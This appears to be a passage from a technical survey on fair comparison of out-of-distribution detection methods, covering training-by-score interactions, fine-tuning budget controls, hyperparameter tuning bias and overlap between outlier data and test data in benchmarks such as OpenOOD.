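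The interaction between training and score can be larger than their separate effects. Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder test in which the detector must accept corrupted and restyled images of the known classes. One of the scores, SHE, compares an input's penultimate features with those of training images from each class. On near-OOD inputs in this test, SHE beat MSP by only 0.42 points on the ordinary network but by 6.52 on the AugMix network, so testing on the ordinary network alone would have given little reason to keep SHE.

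Part of an interaction can be an artefact of AUROC's upper limit of 100. On ImageNet-1K's far-OOD inputs, AugMix adds 1.44 points to MSP's 85.23 but only 0.31 to ASH's 95.74, an interaction of −1.13. As shares of the gap to 100, the gains are closer, at about 10% and 7%. The near-OOD interaction doesn't shrink when measured this way, since AugMix closes 6% of the gap under MSP and 18% under ASH.

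A grid with two recipes and ten scores has 20 cells, but it needs only two trained networks (or two sets of networks, with repeated runs) because all ten scores can use the same checkpoints. A team that proposes a new loss together with a new score has usually trained both networks already, so filling the two missing cells takes little more than running the test images through them again. Scores with adjustable settings, such as the ceiling in ReAct, need retuning for each network because a setting chosen for one network's activations may not suit another's.

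### When the training effect changes sign

AugMix improves both scores on near-OOD inputs, so the choice of score changes only how much it helps. RegMixup, another of the six augmentation methods, adds blends of two training images as a regulariser. On ImageNet-200's near-OOD inputs, it raises MSP by 0.79 points, from 83.34 to 84.13, but lowers ASH by 3.00 points, from 82.38 to 79.38. The interaction is −3.79 points. Two studies of the same networks could therefore correctly report opposite effects of RegMixup if one used MSP and the other used ASH.

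The far-OOD results show the same reversal, with a gain of 0.68 points under MSP and a loss of 1.16 under ASH. The best complete system therefore depends on which inputs the user expects. RegMixup with MSP is the best of the four combinations on near-OOD inputs, while the ordinary network with ASH is the best on far-OOD inputs. If both kinds count equally, the ordinary network with ASH has the higher average, at 88.1 against 87.5 for RegMixup with MSP.

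Such reversals are common in OpenOOD's augmentation results. The table below gives each method's training effect on ImageNet-1K, in percentage points of AUROC, relative to the ordinary network using the same score.

| Augmentation | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, ASH | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleAugment | −0.24 | +0.04 | +0.50 | −0.84 |
| RandAugment | +0.58 | +1.64 | +0.04 | −0.73 |
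| AugMix | +1.47 | +3.99 | +1.44 | +0.31 |
| DeepAugment | +0.65 | +0.97 | +1.03 | −1.84 |
| PixMix | +0.84 | +0.75 | +0.40 | −3.57 |
| RegMixup | +1.02 | +0.28 | +1.08 | −0.39 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps OOD detection and that powerful post-hoc scores amplify the gain. On near-OOD inputs, this holds for four of the six augmentation methods, although the differences are small for most of the four. On far-OOD inputs, all six improve MSP, but five make ASH worse.

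The far-OOD pattern on ImageNet-1K is weaker evidence than it looks, because each entry comes from a single network and all six methods share one baseline. If that baseline network happened to suit ASH unusually well, every augmentation would look bad under ASH. On ImageNet-200, where each result averages three runs, the far-OOD pattern is reversed, and five of the six methods do better relative to the baseline under ASH than under MSP. Only RegMixup has a negative interaction for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs on both datasets.

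### Comparing a new pair with an old pair

The most common faulty comparison sets new training with a new score against old training with an old score. It uses only two cells of the grid, at opposite corners, and the difference between them has three parts:

$$A(T_1,S_1) - A(T_0,S_0) = \big[A(T_1,S_0) - A(T_0,S_0)\big] + \big[A(T_0,S_1) - A(T_0,S_0)\big] + I$$

The brackets contain the training effect under the old score and the score effect on the old network. One measured number can't determine all three parts. If the gain is six points, the training could have contributed all of it, contributed none of it, or done harm that the score more than made up for.

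On ImageNet-1K's near-OOD inputs, AugMix with ASH beats the ordinary network with MSP by 6.14 points, of which 1.47 come from training, 2.15 from the score and 2.52 from their interaction. Even when all four combinations of training and score have been measured, training's share of the gain depends on which is changed first. Changing the training first adds 1.47 points, or 24% of the gain, while changing it after the score adds 3.99, or 65%. The average is 2.73 points, but that is not the effect of training under either MSP or ASH, so it is better to report all four results.

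Comparing CIDER, the contrastive method that normally uses KNN, with MSP on an ordinary network can be misleading because both the training and the score differ. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD inputs, CIDER's AUROC is 90.71, which is 2.68 points above MSP's. But KNN on the ordinary network gets 90.64, so changing the score accounts for 2.61 points of the difference and changing the training for 0.07, well within the variation between runs. On far-OOD inputs, changing the score accounts for 2.23 points and changing the training for 1.75, so the training does seem to contribute there.

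This fault also occurs elsewhere in machine learning. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticises papers that introduce many changes at once without ablation studies, which remove or restore the changes one at a time. It points out that sometimes just one of the changes produces the whole improvement.

Comparing systems that differ in both training and score is reasonable when choosing which one to deploy, as long as the baseline is strong. A hospital already running ASH on an ordinary network should compare AugMix plus ASH with its current result of 78.17, not with MSP's 76.02. Its expected gain on near-OOD inputs is then 3.99 points instead of 6.14.

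### When a network lacks the part that a score needs

Some cells are hard to fill because the network lacks an output that the score requires. CIDER and NPOS, for example, don't produce the logits that MSP, energy and ASH use. The simplest solution is to compare networks using a score that all of them support. Every classifier in these comparisons has penultimate features, so KNN works on both an ordinary network and CIDER.

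Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*. They compared CIDER and NPOS with an ordinary network using KNN for all three, and LogitNorm with the ordinary network using MSP for both. Under the same rule, OpenOOD's results are less favourable to CIDER than its usual comparison with MSP. With KNN on both networks, CIDER beats ordinary training in only three of the eight combinations of dataset and OOD group, and it trails by 7.1 points on CIFAR-100's near-OOD inputs.

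With three of the four cells, a researcher can still divide the difference between opposite corners into a training effect and a score effect, as in the CIDER example above, but can't measure the interaction between them. RotPred is missing the opposite cell, because its score needs a rotation output that the ordinary network doesn't have. But a RotPred network also classifies images, so a researcher can compute MSP on both networks to learn whether the training helps under MSP.

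There are several ways to supply missing logits. ARPL, a method that learns "reciprocal points" far from the features of all the training classes, has no conventional classifier layer. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, treated the reciprocal points as the weights of a linear layer, which let them apply any logit-based score. Genç and colleagues, whose prototype network learns a centre $m_c$ for each class, converted squared distances $D$ from those centres into probabilities:

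$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{-\tau D(f(x),\, m_c)}}{\sum_{k} e^{-\tau D(f(x),\, m_k)}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's feature vector and $\tau$ a constant that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the nearest centre.

Another option is to freeze the network and train a new linear classifier on its features. The ordinary network should get a new classifier in the same way; otherwise the two rows will differ in more than the original training change. The results should be labelled as those of the network plus its added classifier. If none of these options makes sense for a method, it is better to leave the cell empty and limit the claim to the scores that do work.

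Scoring every network the same way can change a conclusion even when each network has a natural score. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD inputs, Genç and colleagues found that their triplet network, scored by the distance to the nearest training example, narrowly beat a cross-entropy network scored by the entropy of its predictions, 88.85 to 88.23. They didn't try a nearest-neighbour score on the cross-entropy network. OpenOOD's result for that combination, with the same architecture and test sets, is 90.64, and the combination also beats the triplet network in the other five comparisons. The comparison is approximate, because the two teams trained their networks separately and OpenOOD's KNN can use a neighbour other than the closest. Still, it suggests that the triplet network's small lead came from its score.

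### Studies that fill in the grid

Researchers have been building such grids since at least 2019. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) combined three kinds of training with six ways of scoring. They trained networks on half the classes of ImageNet and half the classes of the scene dataset Places. One kind of training added background images from the other dataset and pushed the network towards uniform predictions and small features for those images.

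When Roady and colleagues tested the ImageNet network on scenes from Places, the background training raised the AUROC of MSP from 82.3% to 91.0% but lowered that of the Mahalanobis distance from 59.2% to 40.3%, which is worse than chance. The background images also came from Places, so this test favoured the background training. When the OOD inputs were unseen ImageNet classes, MSP gained only one point and the Mahalanobis distance still lost eight.

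Wang and colleagues built a more detailed grid on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch for 200 epochs and averaging five runs. They crossed ordinary cross-entropy, ARPL and outlier exposure with about a dozen scores. In a further experiment, they trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images together with their labels. The table shows some of the average AUROCs over six OOD test sets, in percent. (They used a variant of ARPL called ARPL+CS.)

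| Training recipe | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | Energy with ReAct | Maximum logit with ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.41 | 94.38 | 94.53 | 93.46 | 89.26 |
| ARPL+CS | 93.07 | 95.05 | 95.18 | 95.21 | 91.91 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.57 | 98.58 | 98.57 | 84.51 | 98.49 |
| Cross-entropy with Mixup | 87.82 | 86.57 | 83.48 | 85.79 | Not reported |

Outlier exposure gains 5.16 points under MSP and 9.23 under the maximum logit with ASH, but it loses 8.95 under energy with ReAct. MSP and energy with ReAct are practically tied on the ordinary network, but MSP is 14 points better after outlier exposure. The choice between MSP, maximum logit and energy, however, makes almost no difference once the network has trained on outliers.

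The loss under ReAct comes entirely from the four test sets of scenes. On house numbers and textures, outlier exposure still gains a little, but on one set of cropped scenes it loses almost 22 points. Wang and colleagues found that the largest activations in the later layers separate ID from OOD inputs better after outlier exposure. ReAct clips large activations, so it may be removing the differences that the training created. Wang and colleagues also found that the best clipping level varies from one OOD dataset to another, so a different setting might have reduced the loss.

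ARPL's results also depend on the score, but less strongly. It is 0.34 points worse than cross-entropy under MSP, its usual score, but 0.65 points better under the energy score. Anyone who tested ARPL only with MSP would conclude that the training doesn't help on this benchmark. The gains under the other scores are modest, and the ARPL network classifies the CIFAR-10 test images less accurately, at 91.0% against 95.5%.

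Mixup makes every score in the table worse, though it slightly raises classification accuracy. The energy score loses 11.05 points, about twice as much as MSP, and goes from 1.12 points above MSP to 4.34 below it. Wang and colleagues suggest that Mixup reduces the magnitudes that maximum logit and energy rely on because it divides confidence between two classes. This could also explain why RegMixup works better with MSP than with ASH in OpenOOD, since ASH rescales activations and then computes the energy.

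The interaction may also be large on one set of OOD inputs and absent on another. Wang and colleagues ran the same scores on open-set recognition, a closely related task in which a network learns some of the classes in a dataset and must flag images from the rest. On this task, Mixup raised the average results for MSP, maximum logit and energy by less than 0.4 points each.

In some grids, the same training method wins under every score. Wang and colleagues compared ARPL with cross-entropy on larger images, using unseen categories from ImageNet and from a dataset of bird species. Cross-entropy won under all seven scores they tried, by 2.2 to 2.4 points for five of them and by more for the two based on ODIN, which perturbs the input slightly before computing a softmax score. The conclusion that ARPL training does worse here therefore doesn't depend on the choice of score. Their finding that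 outlier exposure performs poorly at this scale has less support, because they report it only for the maximum logit.

A grid can also show that a training change mainly helps weak scores. Ding and colleagues developed ELogitNorm, a version of LogitNorm that divides the logits by the average distance from an input's features to the boundaries with other classes. They tested it with six scores on CIFAR-10, and all six improved on near-OOD inputs. The gains ranged from 1.26 points for a score based on decision boundaries to 9.74 for SCALE, a relative of ASH that rescales all the activations.

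SCALE gained the most because it started the lowest, at 82.6. The six scores spanned eight points on the ordinary network and about one point after ELogitNorm. The best score on the ordinary network was KNN, at 90.64, and the best result after ELogitNorm was about two points higher. For someone free to choose the score, two points is a better estimate of the benefit than SCALE's 9.74, because it is the difference between the best system without ELogitNorm and the best one with it.

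ELogitNorm works with many scores, which is an advantage in itself if it is uncertain which score will be used. Ding and colleagues found that the original LogitNorm helps with MSP but can severely degrade detection with ReAct. They attribute the degradation to LogitNorm's features collapsing into a few dominant directions, which limits the information available to other scores.

The largest recent comparisons focus on which score suits which network. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc scores with each of 56 training recipes and found that no score was best for every recipe. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) varied the architecture, dataset and training method as well as the score, then asked whether the geometry of a network's features predicts which scores will work on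 it.

Their measurements describe neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier's features to cluster tightly around their class means, while the means spread out evenly and the final-layer weights align with them. Scores based on class centres and decision boundaries did better on more collapsed networks, and scores based on gradients or the overall shape of the feature distribution did better on less collapsed ones. Across training methods, the correlation between a network's geometry and how the scores ranked on it ranged from 0.37 to 0.70.

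Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used these measurements to recommend a shortlist of scores for a new network without any OOD data. They fitted the predictor on the VGG-13 architecture and tested it on ResNet-18. Compared with always using the strongest single score, using the best score from the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the ideal score by 55% to 80%. The practical gain may be smaller, because someone still has to pick one score from the shortlist. But the result suggests that the interaction between training and score is partly predictable from the trained network itself.

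## Matching the fine-tuning budget

A grid of training recipes and scores isolates the effect of a training change only if nothing else differs between its rows. Rows for fine-tuned networks usually differ in other ways too, because fine-tuning adds training as well as a new loss. The network trains on more images, the learning rate rises again, and the developers have often tried several settings and kept the best. Any of these could change AUROC even without the new loss.

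### What a budget contains

A fine-tuning budget has at least seven parts: epochs, learning rate (which scales each weight update), batch size, images seen, trainable parameters (the weights that training can change), hyperparameter trials and accelerator hours. A hyperparameter trial is one training run with one choice of settings. Accelerator hours are the time that GPUs or similar chips run.

Papers tend to report training in epochs, but the number of images in an epoch depends on the size of the dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned with outlier exposure for ten epochs on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and for five on Places365, which has 1.8 million. The CIFAR-10 run therefore processed 500,000 ID images, while the Places365 run processed 9 million. Iterations also need converting, because an iteration is one batch and batch sizes vary. *VOS* (2022) reports 18,000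 iterations for an object detector trained on the PASCAL VOC photographs and 90,000 for one trained on driving scenes.

Outlier images add computation that the epoch count doesn't include. Liu and colleagues paired every 128 ID images with 256 outliers for both energy-margin fine-tuning and outlier exposure. Ten epochs on CIFAR-10 then take about 3,900 steps and process 1.5 million images, a million of them outliers. A network fine-tuned without outliers for the same number of steps would train on the same ID images but use a third of the computation.

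The learning rate matters as much as the number of steps. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 100 epochs from an initial rate of 0.1, then fine-tuned them for ten epochs from 0.001, with the same shape of decay in both phases. At equal batch size, fine-tuning took a tenth as many steps as the original training, at a hundredth of the average rate. The sum of the learning rates over all steps, a crude guide to how far the weights can move, was therefore a thousandth as large.

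The choice of trainable parameters determines which scores can change. If a method updates only the final layer, the penultimate features stay the same, and so do the KNN and Mahalanobis scores computed from them.

Which parts have to match depends on the question:

| Question | Hold equal | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new score help? | Checkpoint; number of settings tried for each score | The score |
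| Does an added loss help? | Starting checkpoint, steps, ID images, batch size, learning-rate schedule, trainable parameters, number of trials | The loss, and any extra hours it needs |
| What is the best use of a given amount of compute? | Total accelerator hours, including tuning | Everything else |
| Which system should this user deploy? | The user's limits on cost and delay | Everything else |

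When a method trains on outliers, its control can't match it in both steps and hours. Matching steps is better for the question about the loss, because both networks then get the same number of updates and see the same ID images. A researcher who worries about the difference in computation can add a second control that trains for the same number of hours.

### The plain fine-tuning control

The plain fine-tuning control is a copy of the starting checkpoint that trains further without the method under test. The procedure has five steps:

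1. Take the checkpoint from which the method starts and compute every score on it.
2. Make two copies. Give both the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size, augmentation and trainable parameters, and the same ID images in the same order if the code allows it.
3. Fine-tune one copy with the method's full loss and the other with ordinary cross-entropy. For outlier exposure and energy-margin fine-tuning, this means setting the weight of the extra term to zero.
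4. Stop both after the same number of steps.
5. Compute every score on both networks, retuning any adjustable settings for each, and record the classification accuracy.

Let $A_0(S)$, $A_c(S)$ and $A_m(S)$ be the AUROC of score $S$ on the original checkpoint, the control and the network fine-tuned with the method. The gain then splits into two parts:

$$A_m(S) - A_0(S) = \big[A_c(S) - A_0(S)\big] + \big[A_m(S) - A_c(S)\big]$$

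The first bracket is the effect of further training, and the second is the effect of the regulariser, the extra term in the loss. The following AUROCs are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Invented example | Energy | KNN |
|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | 88.0 | 90.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning control | 89.3 | 90.1 |
| Fine-tuned with the regulariser | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| Total gain | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Part due to further training | 1.3 | −0.4 |
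| Part due to the regulariser | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Under the energy score, a paper without the control would credit the regulariser with two points when it contributed 0.7. Under KNN the same omission would hide half of the regulariser's effect, because further training did some harm. The total gains also suggest that the regulariser suits the energy score five times as well as KNN, yet its own contribution is about the same under both. This is why every score has to be applied to the control. (Whether 0.7 points is a real difference also depends on seed variance, which a single pair of runs can't reveal.)

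The control can be unfair because developers usually pick a schedule that suits their method, and ordinary cross-entropy might do better with a different one. Most of this problem goes away if the control gets as many tuning trials as the method.

For some methods, the control takes little extra compute. VOS switches on its regulariser two-thirds of the way through training, which is iteration 12,000 of 18,000 on PASCAL VOC. A researcher can save the network at that point and run the last 6,000 iterations twice, with and without the regulariser. This takes a third more iterations than one complete run.

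The main comparisons in the outlier-exposure and energy papers don't control for the ten extra epochs of fine-tuning. Both papers compute their post-hoc baselines on the network before those epochs. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 33.0% for the energy score on the original network and 3.3% after energy-margin fine-tuning. Ten epochs at a low learning rate are unlikely to explain a 30-point drop, so the missing control probably matters little there, but it matters more for methods with reported gains of a point or two.

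The comparison between energy-margin fine-tuning and outlier exposure is better matched, since both used the same outliers, learning rate and batch sizes. Energy-margin fine-tuning had an FPR95 of 3.3% on CIFAR-10, against 8.5% for outlier exposure, and 47.6% against 58.1% on CIFAR-100. The length of training can't explain these gaps, but the choice of score can, because the energy-margin network was scored with energy and the outlier-exposure network with MSP.

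### How detection changes with fine-tuning length

Further training can harm detection even while the classifier keeps working. The best evidence here comes from text. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned three pretrained text encoders (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) to classify newsgroup posts, film reviews and questions. They saved each network at intervals between 1,000 and 20,000 steps and tested several detectors on every checkpoint, repeating the experiment with three seeds. The batch size was 32 and the learning rate was 0.00001.

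The classifiers had converged by 3,000 steps. Their validation loss did not rise even after 20,000 steps, so the usual check for overfitting would not have detected a problem. But detection got worse with longer training for every combination of score and encoder except the Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa. FPR95 (here with OOD texts as the positive class) worsened more than AUROC. Colombo and colleagues recommend stopping early.

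The ranking of the scores also changed. TRUSTED, the team's own score, averages a text's features over all the encoder's layers and measures how central that average is among the training texts of the predicted class. It had the best results on average, but on RoBERTa the Mahalanobis distance overtook it after 10,000 steps. The outcome of comparing two post-hoc scores on a single checkpoint can therefore depend on when training stopped.

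One possible reason for the decline is that cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger logits after the network has learned the right labels, an effect LogitNorm was designed to prevent. That would not explain why feature-based scores also decline, and the study doesn't isolate a cause.

These results may not carry over to image classifiers. At 20,000 steps the encoders had processed 640,000 texts, more than 100 passes through the smallest dataset, which has under 6,000 questions, whereas outlier exposure makes ten passes through CIFAR-10. Still, an image checkpoint has usually converged before fine-tuning begins, so the relevant text results are those after 3,000 steps, when detection declined. If detection declines in the same way with images, comparing a fine-tuned network with its untouched checkpoint understates what the new loss contributes.

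### OpenOOD's arrangement on ImageNet-1K

This problem affects the general verdict most in the ImageNet-1K part of OpenOOD v1.5, because post-hoc detectors win most clearly there. Zhang and colleagues applied the post-hoc scores to the torchvision ResNet-50 checkpoint unchanged. For training-time methods with no official checkpoint, they fine-tuned the same network for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 with batches of 256. With 1.2 million training images, that is about 140,000 steps and 36 million images, counting repeats.

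The results table has no row for a network trained for the same 30 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy, so for the fine-tuned entries, the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of further training. Each official checkpoint was trained with its developers' own recipe and may have had a longer or shorter schedule than the torchvision network. The networks also differ in classification accuracy, which ranges from 72.8% for MOS to 76.6% for RotPred, compared with 76.2% for the torchvision checkpoint.

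This arrangement could favour the training-time family. If further training improves detection, only the fine-tuned networks benefit. Official checkpoints may also have had more tuning than a benchmark team could carry out.

Other aspects of the comparison could favour post-hoc detectors. If longer training harms detection, as it did with text, the fine-tuned networks would perform worse for reasons unrelated to their losses. LogitNorm is 1.4 points behind MSP on near-OOD inputs, and an equal decline in the control would eliminate that gap. A low learning rate may also keep a method from sufficiently changing features that cross-entropy has already shaped, which is a particular concern for methods designed to train from scratch.

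The two kinds of detector were also tuned unequally. For post-hoc scores with adjustable settings, OpenOOD tries several values on validation images and keeps the one with the highest AUROC. For training-time methods, the team generally used the official settings, because a search would have required retraining the network for each value. Some post-hoc scores may also have benefited from earlier work on similar networks. ReAct and ASH, the two best on ResNet-50, did significantly worse on vision transformers, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that designers have tailored most post-hoc methods to networks like ResNet.

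These biases point in both directions and nobody has measured their sizes, so the reported post-hoc lead on ImageNet-1K could be too large or too small. A single 30-epoch run with cross-entropy could serve as the control for every method that used that schedule, and researchers could compute all 19 post-hoc scores on the resulting model.

### Tuning effort and the expected best result

The number of trials matters because researchers report the best one. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's AUROC is normally distributed across reasonable settings with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected AUROC is 90.0 for a method with one trial and 90.8 for the best of 12 trials. Part of that advantage may disappear on new test data if the best trial was lucky on the validation set. The rest is a real improvement that the other method could also have gained with more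 trials.

Liu and colleagues chose the two margins for energy-based fine-tuning from three and four candidate values, which makes 12 combinations. Running each for ten epochs takes 120 epochs, more than the 100 used to train the original CIFAR network in Hendrycks and colleagues' recipe. The plain energy score needs no tuning when the temperature is left at 1. A score such as ReAct has a ceiling on activations to tune, but trying another value only requires recomputing the logits from stored features.

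Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the expected best validation result against the number of trials. The method assumes that researchers choose settings at random. If $V$ is the result of one trial, the best of $n$ trials is at most $v$ only when all $n$ results are at most $v$:

$$P(V_n^* \le v) = P(V \le v)^n$$

The expected best can then be estimated from the trials that a team has already run, by putting the observed proportions $\hat P$ in place of the probabilities:

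$$\hat{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v \,\big(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\big)$$

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average whenever $n$ is above one and the results vary. The formula in effect draws trials with replacement, so it can draw the same trial twice, which wastes a draw. Their correction averages the best result over all sets of $n$ different trials. With $B$ trials sorted from worst to best as $V_{(1)}, \dots, V_{(B)}$, it is

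$$\hat{U}_n = \sum_{j=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\, V_{(j)}$$

For five invented trials with validation AUROCs of 88, 89, 90, 91 and 92, the two formulas give:

| Number of trials $n$ | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| 3 | 91.2 | 91.5 |
| 5 | 91.6 | 92.0 |

The bias can reverse a ranking. In a simulation based on real document classifiers, Tang and colleagues found that, with 25 completed trials, the original estimate ranked the worse of two networks higher for budgets of 20 to 25 trials. They also tested bootstrap confidence intervals, which are computed by resampling the completed trials. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by $n = 20$, even with 50 completed trials. It is therefore safer to use the corrected formula and run many more trials than the largest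 $n$ of interest.

A researcher can compare a post-hoc detector with a training-time method by drawing one such curve for each and ranking them at the relevant budget. The horizontal axis should usually show accelerator hours (the number of trials multiplied by the average time per trial). Counting trials would give equal weight to a ten-epoch fine-tuning run and a change to ReAct's clipping threshold, even though the fine-tuning run takes far more compute.

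Methods can change rank as the budget grows. Dodge and colleagues compared ways of using ELMo, a pretrained language model, in a classifier of film reviews. With less than two hours of computing, simple word vectors without ELMo had the highest expected accuracy. Keeping ELMo frozen was best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning it was best with around ten days. The study measured accuracy instead of OOD detection, but it shows that the choice between freezing and fine-tuning can depend on the budget alone.

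Dodge and colleagues also give a rule for unequal budgets. If the method with the smaller budget wins, the result stands, because more tuning could only help that method. If the other method wins, its larger budget might be the reason. The rule works when the budget is a number of trials, since a researcher can always keep the best earlier trial. Longer training can make detection worse, so the rule works for training length only if the researcher may also keep an earlier checkpoint.

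The rule doesn't settle which comparison is fair on ImageNet-1K, because neither family has the smaller budget in every respect. The fine-tuned networks had more training, while the post-hoc scores had more tuning on that dataset. Dodge and colleagues accept that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, partly because past experience with a familiar method narrows the settings worth trying, and nobody can quantify that experience. They instead ask for full reporting, which was rare in the 50 papers they sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the range searched.

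### What else the same compute would buy

A training-time method can beat its plain fine-tuning control and still be a poor use of compute. The obvious alternative is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several ordinary networks trained separately. Whether the same compute could train an ensemble depends on whether the hyperparameter search is counted. The ten epochs of outlier exposure on CIFAR process 1.5 million images, less than a third of the 5 million in an ordinary 100-epoch run, so that compute wouldn't train even one extra network. A full search over the 12 energy margins processes 18 million images, which is enough to train three more ordinary networks and, with the original, make an ensemble of four.

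The ensemble uses the same compute as fine-tuning only during training. In use, it takes about four times as long per image, while the fine-tuned network takes no longer than before. However, the ensemble needs neither outliers nor margins. A paper whose method requires an extensive search should therefore include an ensemble as a baseline and report the ensemble's running time alongside its AUROC.

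Better ordinary training is another alternative, with some evidence from ImageNet-1K to support it. A network trained with AugMix beats all seven training-time methods on near-OOD inputs, even with plain MSP as its score. The networks did not have equal budgets, and each result comes from one run, but a team able to retrain should at least try a general-purpose augmentation before a specialised loss.

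### When to charge the whole cost to the training-time method

A practitioner with a finished network could object that most of this matching is irrelevant. A hospital with a working classifier can add the energy score without any training. To use outlier exposure, it has to collect outliers, search for settings, run the fine-tuning and validate the classifier again, because its predictions may have changed. Nobody at the hospital would deploy the plain fine-tuning control, so the relevant baseline is the network it already has. On this view, a comparison should count all the extra training against the training-time method and credit it with the whole gain, including any part that comes from training longer.

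This is the right way to account for that decision, but a claim that the new loss works still needs the control. The control can also save the hospital money, because if ordinary fine-tuning produces most of the gain, the hospital can skip the outliers and the margin search.

The calculation changes if no trained network exists yet. The team has to train a classifier anyway, and LogitNorm adds almost no compute because it only replaces one loss with another. VOS adds its regulariser only in the last third of training. Counting the complete training run against these methods would include compute that the post-hoc detector also needs.

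Scoring time can also change which method uses less compute overall, since some post-hoc scores are slow. Suppose 20 accelerator hours of fine-tuning let a user replace a score that adds one millisecond per image with one that adds almost no time. The time saved would exceed the time spent on fine-tuning after about 72 million images. A busy photo service might process that many in a day, but a hospital might never reach that number.

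## Matching the data used for training, tuning and choosing checkpoints

Two detectors with equal compute budgets may still have benefited very unequally from OOD images. Researchers can train a detector on outlier data, use OOD validation images to choose a score's settings, and use OOD results to decide which epoch's checkpoint to keep. Training on outlier data usually helps only training-time methods. Validation images help post-hoc scores most, because trying another setting for them takes almost no compute. Choosing among epochs also favours training-time methods, because post-hoc methods start from a finished network with only one checkpoint.

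### How OpenOOD separates the images

In the second version of OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues require the OOD classes for training, validation and testing to be different. To build an outlier set for CIFAR, called TIN-597, they took the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 that are related to CIFAR's classes. For ImageNet-200, the outliers come from the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K.

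| ID dataset | Outliers for training | OOD validation images | OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 held-out classes | The other CIFAR dataset, the rest of Tiny ImageNet, digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-800 | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O | SSB-hard, NINCO, iNaturalist, textures, the rest of OpenImage-O |
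| ImageNet-1K | None | As for ImageNet-200 | As for ImageNet-200 |

The first version's outlier classes overlapped with its test classes, which Zhang and colleagues say "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem". If a network has learned to be unsure about photographs of teapots, testing it on more teapots doesn't measure how it treats unfamiliar objects.

Outlier exposure did badly on CIFAR-10 in that version, even though this overlap should have helped it. The ID images among its outliers probably hurt it more than the overlap helped, because they trained the network to make low-confidence predictions on ID inputs as well.

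The new version keeps the classes separate but reuses image sources. TIN-597, the validation images for the CIFAR benchmarks and the Tiny ImageNet test images all come from ImageNet. On the ImageNet benchmarks, the validation images come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the three far-OOD test sets.

### Outlier exposure by test set

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure has an AUROC of 88.30 on near-OOD inputs and 81.41 on far-OOD inputs, which is 8.0 and 3.7 points higher than MSP on an ordinary network (80.27 and 77.76). But the near-OOD figure is the average of two very different results. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the AUROC for each test set, and its averages for outlier exposure match OpenOOD's. The table compares outlier exposure with VOS, which trains without outlier images and has a near-OOD average close to MSP's.

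| OOD test set for CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | VOS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 76.70 | 79.14 |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 99.89 | 82.73 |
| Handwritten digits (far) | 80.68 | 82.29 |
| House numbers (far) | 84.37 | 84.23 |
| Textures (far) | 82.18 | 78.41 |
| Scenes (far) | 78.39 | 80.34 |

Outlier exposure scores 17 points higher than VOS on Tiny ImageNet but more than two points lower on CIFAR-10. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, outlier exposure wrongly accepts 0.2% of the Tiny ImageNet images and 61% of the CIFAR-10 images. The two methods are about equal on average across the four far-OOD sets.

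The shared source is the most likely reason for the near-perfect result. The training outliers and the Tiny ImageNet test images are all downsized ImageNet photographs, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the Tiny Images collection. A network could therefore separate CIFAR-100 from Tiny ImageNet by learning how the two collections differ in framing and resizing, without learning much about unfamiliar classes. That shortcut doesn't work on CIFAR-10 images, where outlier exposure does worst.

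Averaging the two near-OOD results hides a difference between them that matters to users. A detector may perform about as well as it did on Tiny ImageNet if the OOD inputs are much like the training outliers. A user who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect should give more weight to the other five test sets.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, outlier exposure generalises better. Its AUROC is 90.54 on CIFAR-100 images and 99.11 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with the 87.19 and 88.87 that *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) lists for MSP. The gain on CIFAR-100 images is about a third as large as the gain on Tiny ImageNet. The paper leaves outlier exposure out of its near-OOD table because the outliers resemble Tiny ImageNet. That objection doesn't apply to the CIFAR-100 result, so listing the test sets separately would have been more informative.

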